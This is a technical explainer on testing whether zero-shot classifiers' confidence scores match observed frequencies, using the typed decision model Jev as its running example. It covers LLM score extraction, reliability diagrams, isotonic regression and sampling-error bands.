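# Calibration of classifier probabilities: how to test whether a zero-shot system's confidence scores match observed frequencies

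## What it means for a confidence score to match observed frequencies

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam. Along with each answer, it usually returns a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is right. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies of right answers, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right, about 60% of those with a score of 0.6 are right, and so on for every score it returns. Similarly, if weather forecasts are calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain over the long run.

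A company may let a program close every ticket with a confidence score above 0.95 and send the rest to a person. If the scores are higher than the system's actual accuracy, the program closes tickets that a person should have seen.

People usually build a classifier by fitting a model to labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct answers are already recorded. A zero-shot system needs no labelled examples for the task at hand (a "shot" is an example). The user describes the task in words and lists the possible answers, and the system returns an answer with a probability. The best-known system built for this purpose is Jev, which TypeSafe AI opened to early users in September 2026. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) describes Jev as taking any task through its prompt, as a chatbot does, but returning a probability for each option instead of text. *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026) points out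 that when the list of labels changes, the owner of an ordinary classifier often has to collect new data and retrain, whereas the user of a zero-shot system only has to edit a line of text.

### Yes/no answers

Take a classifier that answers yes/no questions. Let Y be 1 when the right answer is yes and 0 when it is no, and let p̂ be the probability that the classifier gives to yes. The classifier is calibrated if

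P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

for every value p that it returns. The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the share of yes cases among those where the classifier returned p. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, explains it with mail: gather the emails with a spam probability of 0.7, and about 70% of them should be spam.

Suppose a classifier has answered 1,000 questions, and these questions are the whole population of interest, so there is no sampling error.

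| Probability given to yes | Cases | Right answer was yes | Observed frequency of yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 60 | 0.15 |

The middle group's score matches its observed frequency. The other two scores are each off by 0.05 and too extreme, so the classifier is overconfident. Where it gives yes a probability of 0.9, yes is right 85% of the time, and where it gives yes 0.1, yes is right 15% of the time. These errors cancel in the average. The mean of the 1,000 probabilities is 0.5, and exactly 500 of the right answers are yes, so comparing only those two figures would miss the errors. But if acting on a yes makes money only when the chance of yes is at least 0.88, a score of 0.9 appears to justify acting on 400 cases, and doing so would lose money.

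Calibration describes groups of predictions, so a single outcome can't refute a score of 0.7, whether or not the email turns out to be spam. If 200 cases score 0.5 and half are positive, each may have been a toss-up on which a careful expert could only have guessed. Or 100 may have been clearly positive and 100 clearly negative, and the classifier couldn't tell them apart. The scores are calibrated either way. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains that the probability of an event given the score is the average of the event's probability given the input, over all inputs that receive that score. That average can equal the score even when no individual input's probability does.

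A group has to come from somewhere, so calibration has no meaning until someone names a population. The P in the definition is a probability over cases from some source, such as one company's mail in March. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, accordingly begin with a joint distribution of inputs and right answers and define calibration relative to it. The classifier alone is just a rule that turns inputs into numbers, and nobody can find its calibration by inspecting the rule. Asked whether a spam filter is calibrated, one has to ask back: on whose mail? (Molas rests most of the case against Jev on this, since two companies can define spam identically, receive different mail, and get the same score for the same message.)

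### Accuracy and discrimination are different things

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives a simple example of how it differs from calibration. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong 30% of the time. Conversely, a system that always gives 0.6 and is right 99% of the time is accurate but badly calibrated.

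In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose the classifier picks whichever answer it rates more likely, and picks yes when the two tie. It gets 340 right in the top group, 340 in the bottom group and 100 in the middle, for an accuracy of 78%. Its average confidence in the answers it picks is 0.82, which implies 820 correct answers, 40 more than it gets. If the scores were calibrated, the user could have used them to predict the number of correct answers without checking any, which is probably the best practical reason to want calibration.

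Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, or yes cases from no cases, whatever their numerical values. ICLR Blogposts' guide gives the example of an image classifier that is right on half of its images. If it gives every answer a score of 0.5, the scores are calibrated but don't show which answers to double-check. If it instead gives 0.8 to one half of the images, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.2 to the other half, where it is right 20% of the time, the scores are still calibrated, and a user can discard the low half and keep answers that are 80% accurate. If it gives the same halves 0.9 and 0.7, the scores are far too high, but they sort the images exactly as well as before, and keeping only the answers scored above 0.8 still gives 80% accuracy.

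In this last version, the user can't tell from the scores where to set the threshold. The average score over all the images is 0.8, so a user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the scores would keep every image and get 50%. Scores with good discrimination but bad calibration are usable only by someone who has correct labels to set the threshold with.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case has a higher score than a randomly chosen no case, with a tie counting as half; 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For the 1,000 answers, AUROC is 0.836. Changing every 0.9 to 0.85 and every 0.1 to 0.15 makes the classifier perfectly calibrated, but AUROC stays at 0.836 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which hasn't changed. Accuracy also stays at 78%.

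Perfect calibration is easy to achieve if nothing else is required. Half of the 1,000 right answers are yes, so a program that ignored its input and always returned 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on this population, while the classifier in the table, with its 78% accuracy, is not. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier is always calibrated if it groups inputs by the value of some function, whatever the function, and gives every input the class frequencies of its group. If the function gives every input a different value, the classifier is ideal. If the function is constant, the classifier returns the base rate (the share of cases that belong to each class) for every input. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show whether a classifier is any good.

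### More than two options

When a question has three or more possible answers, the classifier returns a list of probabilities that add up to 1. People use "calibrated" to describe several different properties of that list.

Top-label calibration concerns only the probability of the chosen answer. Among answers given a probability of 0.8, 80% should be right. Vaicenavicius and colleagues complain that much of the machine-learning literature calls a model perfectly calibrated when it has only this property. Class-by-class calibration takes each option separately. Among all inputs for which the classifier gives "billing" a probability of 0.3, whether or not it chose billing, billing should be the right answer 30% of the time. Whole-vector calibration is stricter still and requires that, among all inputs that receive exactly the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the three options are right 60%,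 30% and 10% of the time.

A classifier can easily pass the top-label test and fail the others. Suppose a classifier routes support tickets to a billing, technical or sales team. It sends 100 tickets to billing with a probability of 0.8, and 90 of them belong there. It sends another 100 to technical, also with a probability of 0.8, and 70 of them belong there. Overall, 160 of the 200 are correct, which is exactly 0.8, so top-label calibration holds. But a score of 0.8 corresponds to 90% accuracy for billing and 70% for technical, so neither class is calibrated on its own.

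A top-label test also ignores the probabilities assigned to all the other labels. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine two classifiers that are given the same road image. Both assign 0.9 to "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to a person and the other assigns it to an animal. A self-driving car might need to respond quite differently to these two outputs, but a top-label test treats them as the same.

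Their main example is sharper, because it passes the class-by-class test too. A classifier with three classes returns six different vectors, each equally often. Each row below is one vector, and the number in brackets is the true frequency of that class among the inputs that receive the vector:

| Vector | First class | Second class | Third class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
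| 2 | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 3 | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 4 | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 5 | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 6 | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The top probability is always 0.6, and the chosen class is right with frequencies 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6. The first class gets a probability of 0.1 in the first two rows, where its true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.0, which average 0.1. The averages match in the same way for every class at every predicted value. But no row has predicted probabilities that all match the true frequencies. For example, the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.1 in the second row, but inputs with that vector never belong to the first class.

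For yes/no questions the class-by-class and whole-vector forms coincide, since the probability of no is 1 minus the probability of yes. The top-label form differs from them, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues write that it coincides too. If 380 of the 400 cases at 0.9 in the earlier set of 1,000 answers were yes, and the 400 cases at 0.1 were unchanged, the classifier would have a confidence of 0.9 in all 800 of these answers and be right in 380 + 340 = 720 of them, exactly 90%. It would pass the top-label test, but yes would be right 95% of the time where its score was 0.9 and 15% of the time where its score was 0.1. The errors are in opposite directions and cancel, as they did with the two support teams. So the result of a calibration test on a yes/no system can depend on whether the tester used the probability of yes or the probability of the chosen answer.

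Calibration seems to mean that the whole vector of probabilities, one for each option, matches observed frequencies. With many options, almost nobody can test this because too few inputs share any one vector, so testers check a weaker property. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 37 public datasets. They tested the top probability on questions with several options and the probability of yes on yes/no questions.

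### Jev and the claim its maker makes

Jev is a typed decision model that returns a probability for each option the user defines. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists the question types. A Choice question picks one option from a list, a Score question places the input on a scale of described levels, and a Noul question asks whether a statement is true and returns a single number from 0 to 1. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an unofficial explainer, applies all of them to one support ticket, in which a customer writes that a third payout this week has bounced and that two contractors need paying by Friday. Jev gave probabilities of 0.97 to the billing team (out of four teams), 0.89 to the customer needing a reply today, 0.66 to "Frustrated" on a four-level scale from calm to angry, and 0.07 to the customer asking for a refund.

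TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), announced the model in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* with the promise that "[a]ll answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores." The company calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The announcement limits the promise to what Almeida calls System One tasks, the quick judgments that the product is for, but not to any subject, language or kind of user.

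Almeida describes calibration in more than one way. The same announcement defines "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which only requires the scores to be in the right order. The image classifier whose scores of 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to accuracies of 80% and 20% meets this definition, but its scores are badly wrong as probabilities. A profile of the company, AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), describes the training goal more strictly. Answers with a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time. The stricter definition is the one worth testing because it is what "calibrated" means and what a user relies on when writing a threshold of 0.95 into a program.

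For Choice and Score questions, Jev returns a value named "confidence" that is different from the probabilities it also returns. By the formula in Jev's documentation, which Deußer and colleagues reproduce, the confidence for a question with K options is (K × p − 1) / (K − 1), where p is the highest probability. It ranges from 0, when all the options are equally likely, to 1. With four options and a top probability of 0.7, the confidence is 0.6. If Jev were perfectly calibrated, such answers would be right 70% of the time, and a tester who compared the 0.6 with outcomes would wrongly conclude that Jev was miscalibrated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, the probability that one specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers. In those terms, Jev's top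 probability is the confidence, and the value that TypeSafe calls confidence works more like an inverse measure of uncertainty.

Developers of general language models had mostly avoided the subject of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine report results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports a calibration result. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was an earlier exception. TypeSafe led its advertising for Jev with calibration, and people adopted the product quickly. Ling and colleagues counted 1,865 new public code repositories that used Jev within a week of its release. Molas's post, with its flat denial in the title, appeared on September 23, eight days after the release.

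Those repositories also show how many different uses the claim has to cover. Ling and colleagues sorted 2,170 public projects into 18 kinds, from code review to robot control, and the largest kind, games and simulation, holds only about a tenth of them. Even these kinds are broader than a niche, which is one kind of input that a deployed system receives, with its own task, source, language or population. Void clauses in German consumer contracts are one niche, and toxic messages to a chatbot are another. Each niche is a population in the sense of the definition, with its own observed frequencies, so a system's scores can match the frequencies in one niche but not in another. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports an average gap between probability and frequency of 0.020 or less for every zero-shot system on a set of customer requests, and of 0.214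 to 0.340 on a set of hate-speech posts. To find out which of these a new niche resembles, someone has to compare scores with correct answers from that niche, and most people who choose a zero-shot system do so because they have no correct answers.

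## Where a zero-shot system's probability comes from

Before comparing scores with correct answers, a tester has to decide which number to use as the score. Someone using a language model to sort support tickets could read a probability from the model's internals, ask the model how sure it is, or run it ten times and count how often it gives the same answer. These numbers usually differ, and one can be well calibrated while the others are poorly calibrated.

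### Probabilities of the words in a label

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. To score a label, software looks up the probability of each of its tokens in turn and multiplies them, or equivalently adds their logarithms. The label probabilities usually add up to less than 1 because the model could have written something else, so the software divides each by the total for all the allowed labels, which is called renormalisation. The highest result becomes the confidence score.

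Suppose a bank allows two labels, "refund" (one token) and "card not working" (three). The model gives "refund" a probability of 0.2. It gives "card" 0.1, then "not" and "working" 0.9 each, so the second label gets 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The two probabilities sum to 0.281, so after renormalisation "refund" has a probability of 0.2 / 0.281 = 0.71.

This rule works against long labels, since every extra token can only lower the product. A common correction, length normalisation, divides the sum of logarithms by the number of tokens. "Card not working" then scores 0.43 against 0.2 and becomes the answer, with a probability of 0.68. A milder correction, which Google proposed for machine translation, divides by ((5 + n)/6)^0.6, where n is the number of tokens, and makes "refund" the answer again with 0.62. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) proposes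 counting only the tokens at which the allowed labels diverge. Once the model has written "card", only one label remains possible, so "not" and "working" are not counted and "refund" gets 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67. The same model output could therefore give the user a probability of 0.71, 0.62 or 0.67 for "refund", or 0.68 for "card not working".

In Cook and Song's tests, the choice among these rules rarely changed the answers but could greatly change calibration. Qwen 3.5 9B was right 75% of the time with either form of length normalisation. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy, was 0.328 when all tokens were counted and 0.053 when only the diverging tokens were counted. This is probably because the remaining tokens have probabilities near 1, which raises the average of even absurd labels. If a label's first token has a probability of 0.00001 and five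 near-certain tokens follow, its length-normalised score is about 0.15, and dozens of such labels will flatten the whole distribution.

Software can avoid long labels by listing the options as A, B, C and reading the probability of each letter in one step. This is fast, but the model may favour certain letters or positions whatever the input. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes such biases from option order and label wording. AnyJev, an open system that turns existing language models into typed decision models, first corrects for the model's prior preference for each label. One can estimate this preference by giving the model a blank input. AnyJev then applies temperature scaling, which uses a single fitted number to sharpen or soften all the probabilities.

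### What renormalisation throws away

Suppose a model has to label an enthusiastic film review as "joy" or "sadness". Its most probable next word is "thrilling", and it gives "joy" a probability of only 0.03 and "sadness" 0.001. Renormalising over the two labels turns these into 0.97 and 0.03. The score of 0.97 looks like near-certainty, although the model put 97% of its probability on other words.

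Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, call this effect renormalisation bias and argue that it makes zero-shot classifiers overconfident. Their remedy, semantic softmax, takes the model's 50 most probable tokens and compares each with every label, using the model's word vectors. A token close enough to a label adds its probability to that label, weighted by similarity. They tested the method on two small models, using Reddit comments sorted into 28 emotions and online comments whose toxicity human raters disagreed about. For Qwen-3-1.7B, ECE fell from 0.574 to 0.069 on emotions and from 0.482 to 0.108 on toxicity.

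Any method that softened the scores would have achieved some of this improvement, because the model was bad at naming emotions and its near-certain scores were bound to be wrong. But the neighbouring words also carried some information, since the labels improved too. Macro-F1, which measures the quality of the labels from 0 to 1 and weights every class equally, rose from 0.229 to 0.267 on the emotions. Softening every score equally would have left the labels unchanged.

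How much renormalisation matters depends on the prompt. Deußer and colleagues gave each option a one-token code and told two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, to reply with the code only. The models' median total probability on the valid codes was 0.997 and 1.000 respectively, and it was at least 0.93 for 99% of questions, so renormalisation discarded almost nothing. Gemma was still badly overconfident on multiple-option questions, with an average top probability of 0.936 and an accuracy of 72.8%, and renormalisation can't explain that gap. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can check how much renormalisation discards, without labelled data, by adding up the raw probabilities of the allowed labels. A low total may also mean that none of the options fits the input.

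### Asking the model, or running it again

Many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities, but a user can still ask for a confidence rating in the reply. Cook and Song asked for a percentage in some runs, and in others offered five phrases from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which they converted to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Models that gave the percentage after the label had slightly better scores than models that gave it before.

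Another method is to run the model several times with some randomness and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the probability. Cook and Song ran each input ten times and left out unusable replies, so with two failures they divided by eight. This score measures how consistently the model gives an answer, so a model that makes the same mistake in all ten runs scores 1.

The P(True) method shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". The resulting score is also a token probability, but for a different question. It covers only the chosen answer, so it isn't enough on its own to test class-by-class calibration.

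### Better ordering or better calibration

Cook and Song compared all these methods on eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and five English datasets. The datasets cover fact-checking (3 labels), film-review sentiment (5), newsgroup topics (20), banking queries (77) and requests to a virtual assistant (151). The models answered without reasoning first, and each combination of method and dataset had a single prompt. The averages below exclude the two Llama 3.2 models. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, not yes cases from no cases.

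| Source of the score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities, summed over the whole label | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Token probabilities, length-normalised, diverging tokens only | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| Letter codes | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Percentage stated after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
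| Verbal scale after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |

Token-based scores separate right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence or repeated sampling. But the verbal scale has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and the best Brier score (the mean squared difference between score and outcome).

Both can be true because calibration and discrimination are separate properties. The image classifier with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 ranked its answers well although its scores were far too high. A model that reports "very confident" for every answer can be close to calibrated but cannot rank its answers. If each answer gets 0.8 and 72% are right, the gap between score and accuracy is only 0.08, but AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are the same.

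Cook and Song's results look like milder versions of these two cases. A program that gives every answer a score of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, which was 0.277 for the models that wrote out the full label. Summed token probabilities lowered the ECE only to 0.223, which suggests that most of them were close to 1. The verbal scale has only five values, so it produces many ties, which Cook and Song give as the likely reason for its low AUROC. Its good calibration also depends partly on the researchers' decision to treat "very confident" as 80%. Had they chosen 95%, the same replies would have produced a different ECE.

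The advantage in calibration is less certain than the advantage in discrimination. The verbal scale's 0.150 and the second row's 0.185 were both statistically indistinguishable from the best-ranked method, and the lowest ECE of any single combination, 0.053, came from Qwen 3.5 9B with token probabilities. With a small labelled set, token probabilities are probably the better starting point, because temperature scaling can reduce overconfident scores while nearly preserving their order, and no rescaling can break the ties in a five-value scale. Without labels, the temperature can't be fitted, and users may have to choose between scores that rank examples usefully and scores that are roughly right on average.

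### Similarity between an image and a caption

Image classifiers such as CLIP compute probabilities from similarity scores. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, turns an image and a piece of text into vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between them. A higher cosine means a better match. To classify a photo, software compares it with a caption for each option, such as "a photo of a dog", multiplies the cosines by 100 and applies softmax to get probabilities.

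The factor of 100 turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. If the dog caption has a cosine of 0.27 and the cat caption 0.25, the logits are 27 and 25, and the probability of "dog" is 0.88. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.55 first would lower it to 0.78. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, found a best temperature of about 1.55 for one version of CLIP and about 1.35 for another. They fitted one temperature per version on ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and used it for other datasets and caption wordings. This lowered one version's average ECE from 6.3% to 2.2%, while fitting on labels from the target dataset lowered it to 0.9%. Versions with an older architecture and smaller training sets started at about 27% and still had 6% to 8% after the same correction.

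### The typed decision model and its "confidence"

An ordinary classifier has one output for each class, fixed during training. A typed decision model can't have fixed outputs, because the user supplies new options with every request. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) describes the solution. One function, shared by all options, scores each option's description given the input, the question and the other options, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Laya, an open-weights model of this kind, a marker token stands before each option, the network reads everything in one pass, and a small final network converts the vector at each marker into a score. TypeSafe hasn't published how Jev scores its options.

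The result is a distribution over only the options, so there is no probability on other text to discard. Laya's developer, like TypeSafe, states calibration as a training goal, whereas ordinary language-model training and training on human preferences don't require a model's stated probability to match how often it is right. The user's wording can still affect the result. Deußer and colleagues stopped using numbers as option keys after the key "36" matched the answer to a question about which element has atomic number 36.

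The probability also depends on how the question is asked. A user can ask Jev for one choice among ten options, or ask ten separate yes/no questions and renormalise the answers. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early studies of such systems, cites a workload on which the yes/no version was much better calibrated. A calibration result for one version therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

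Jev's probabilities are also coarse, and they vary between identical requests. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study that reruns political science research with Jev, found that every probability was a multiple of 0.01 and that 14.8% of the Choice and Score probabilities were exactly zero. It infers that Jev rounds anything below 0.005 to zero. Across 1,000 requests that were each sent twice, Jev returned the same choice 98.0% of the time but the same probabilities only 40.7% of the time. Each option's probability moved by 0.012 on average, so the second decimal is partly noise.

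The biggest potential mistake is to treat the value that Jev calls "confidence" as the top option's probability, p. With K options, that value is (K × p − 1) / (K − 1), which is lower than p by (1 − p) / (K − 1). For a given p, the gap is largest when there are few options.

| Options | Confidence when the top probability is 0.7 | Confidence when it is 0.9 | Top probability behind a confidence of 0.6 |
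| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 77 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

If the top probabilities are perfectly calibrated, plotting this value against accuracy will make the system look underconfident, with an average gap equal to the error rate divided by K − 1. A perfectly calibrated system with 80% accuracy on two-option questions would seem to have an ECE of 0.20. The mistake can also hide real overconfidence. For example, if four-option answers with a top probability of 0.7 are right only 60% of the time, the reported confidence of 0.6 matches the accuracy.

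The formula does not change the ranking of answers as long as the number of options stays the same. Brom and Weigang prove that, for fixed K, every threshold on the top probability has an equivalent threshold on Jev's confidence that accepts exactly the same answers. This equivalence fails when a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, as the last column of the table shows. Careful testers therefore use the returned probabilities instead, as Deußer and colleagues and *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) did. Confidence works differently for Score questions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains that probability on a neighbouring level of the scale lowers the confidence less than the same probability on a distant level.

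Other products use "confidence" to mean something else. Laya returns the top probability as "answer_confidence", and its "confidence" is 1 minus the ratio of the distribution's entropy to the logarithm of K, the number of options. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so this value also depends on the lower probabilities. For (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) it is 0.14, and for (0.55, 0.45, 0) it is 0.37, although the first answer has the higher top probability. With three or more options, the two scores can rank answers differently, and a threshold on one has no exact equivalent on the other.

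### One answer, or the model's chance of getting it right

A tester who has chosen a confidence score still has to decide which event it should predict. When a model's answers vary from run to run, "the probability that it is right" can mean the probability that a particular answer is right, or the probability that the model answers the question correctly when asked. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call these targets response calibration and capability calibration, respectively.

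Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of runs. The ideal capability score is 0.7, while the ideal response score is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. A constant score of 0.7 describes the model's ability perfectly, but its expected squared error against single answers is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected response loss equals the capability loss plus the variance of correctness, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A score of 0.9 would have a capability loss of 0.04 and an expected response loss of 0.25.

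To see whether the difference matters in practice, they estimated each question's success rate from 100 sampled answers. Among trivia questions where one sampled answer was wrong, success rates ranged from 0 to 1. They also tried to predict the chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts at competition mathematics problems. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, predictions made by knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.0804, against 0.0002 for predictions made from the estimated success rate.

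Cook and Song showed the model its answer and asked whether it was correct, while Yang and colleagues showed it only the question and asked whether it could answer. The accuracy of these self-reports varies by model. On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the probabilities gpt-oss-20b stated had a squared error of 0.058, against 0.237 for random numbers. Those Qwen3-8B stated had a larger error than random numbers, 0.409 against 0.280.

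If seven of ten repeated runs agree, a tester can compare the 0.7 with whether the majority answer is right or with how often a single run is right. The score may be calibrated for one of these targets and not the other. The two targets are the same for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. Most of the methods in Cook and Song's comparison do this because the software takes the most probable label, and Jev comes close, having repeated its choice in 98% of identical requests.

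## Reliability diagrams, sampling error and tests of calibration

After choosing which number to test and which event it should predict, a tester compares the two on labelled cases. A reliability diagram, the usual way to show this comparison, plots observed frequency against stated probability.

To draw a reliability diagram, the tester sorts the cases into bins by stated probability and plots each bin's observed frequency against its mean score. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The classifier with 1,000 yes/no answers returns only three distinct scores, so each score can have its own bin. Its points are (0.1, 0.15), (0.5, 0.50) and (0.9, 0.85). The left point is above the diagonal and the right one is below it, which indicates overconfidence when the horizontal axis shows the probability of yes. In a top-label diagram, overconfidence puts points below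 the diagonal.

Testers usually add a histogram below the diagram showing the number of cases in each bin, here 400, 200 and 400. Without it, readers can't tell whether a point rests on three cases or 400. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also prefer to plot the gap between frequency and score instead of the frequency itself. A calibrated system's points then lie on a horizontal line at zero, where small gaps are easier to see. For questions with three options, they draw a triangle in which each position represents a full list of probabilities, with an arrow from the average prediction in each bin to the frequencies observed in that bin. This works for up to four options. With more, the tester has to merge options or go back to the top label.

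### How the bins change the picture

Most systems return more than three scores. Suppose the 400 answers near 0.9 had four different scores, with 100 cases each, and yes was right 74, 90, 80 and 96 times, still 340 in total.

| Bins between 0.8 and 1 | Points on the diagram (mean score, observed frequency) |
| --- | --- |
| One | (0.90, 0.85) |
| Two of equal width | (0.85, 0.82), (0.95, 0.88) |
| Four of equal width | (0.82, 0.74), (0.88, 0.90), (0.92, 0.80), (0.98, 0.96) |
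| Isotonic regression | (0.82, 0.74), (0.88, 0.85), (0.92, 0.85), (0.98, 0.96) |

The same 400 cases give different reliability diagrams depending on the number of bins. With one bin, the system looks slightly overconfident. With two, the overconfidence seems to grow with the score. With four, the points zigzag, and a reader might conclude that a score of 0.92 is worse than one of 0.88.

The number of bins can change the diagram for real forecasts too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams look very different. The 10-bin diagram has a sharp spike near 0.25 that comes from a bin with few forecasts.

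Equal-width bins work poorly when scores cluster, as they do in overconfident models. Gemma's average top probability is 0.936, so the last of ten equal-width bins would probably hold most of the cases, and estimates in the other bins would be noisy. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of cases, so they are narrow where scores are dense and very wide where scores are rare. They also handle tied scores badly. If a tester cut the original 1,000 answers into ten bins of 100, the 400 answers at 0.9 would fill four bins, and the heights of those four points would depend on the order of the rows in the file. The verbal scale with five values has the same problem.

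Isotonic regression removes the need to choose bins. It finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. The standard method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, starts with each distinct score as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two, and it stops when no such pair remains. In the example, the observed frequency falls from 0.90 at a score of 0.88 to 0.80 at a score of 0.92, so the algorithm merges these scores into one group with a frequency of 0.85. The frequencies are then 0.74, 0.85 and 0.96, so it stops.

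Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan call the resulting plot a CORP diagram, which stands for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. Each horizontal stretch of the curve is a bin, and the algorithm sets the number of bins and their boundaries from the data. In the diagram for the European weather centre's rain forecasts for Niamey, one bin covers forecast probabilities from 0.17 to 0.38, and it rained on 12.5% of those days. The next covers 0.40 to 0.81, and it rained on 48.1%. In simulations, the CORP curve was closer to the true curve than every binning scheme the three tried, at every sample size.

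Isotonic regression assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. This is reasonable for most classifiers but not guaranteed for a zero-shot system on an unfamiliar kind of input. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns that the method gives worse results if the true curve falls anywhere. In the diagram, such a dip appears as a long flat stretch, which a reader could mistake for a lack of information in the scores. At the ends of the curve, the fit can also be too extreme. If the ten highest-scoring cases all happen to be yes, the fitted frequency there is exactly 1, even though ten cases are a small sample.

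### How far a calibrated system strays by chance

So far the 1,000 answers have been the whole population. Suppose now that they are a random sample from a much larger stream, which is the situation of anyone who labels some cases to test a system. Even a perfectly calibrated system would then rarely land exactly on the diagonal. Among n cases with a score of p, the observed frequency has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of

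√(p(1 − p) / n)

if the system is calibrated. For a score of 0.9 and 400 cases, that is √(0.09 / 400) = 0.015. The observed frequency of 0.85 is 0.05 too low, or 3.3 standard errors. A calibrated system would do that badly or worse in the same direction about once in a thousand samples. With 40 cases the standard error is 0.047, and the same gap of 0.05 is about one standard error. It amounts to 34 yes answers where 36 were expected, and a calibrated system would get 34 or fewer about one time in five. So the 40 cases prove nothing.

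A consistency band adds this calculation to the diagram. Bröcker and Smith, who worked on weather forecasts, proposed drawing at each point the range in which a calibrated system's frequency would usually fall. To find the range without a formula, a computer keeps the scores, draws a random outcome for each case (yes with probability 0.9 if the score is 0.9), computes the diagram, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the simulated frequencies at each score form a 90% band.

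| Score | Observed frequency | 90% band, 1,000 cases | 90% band, 100 cases in the same proportions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.875 to 0.925 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.075 to 0.125 | 0.02 to 0.18 |

Two of the three points are outside the band with 1,000 cases, but all three are well inside it with 100, even though each point's distance from the diagonal is the same at both sample sizes.

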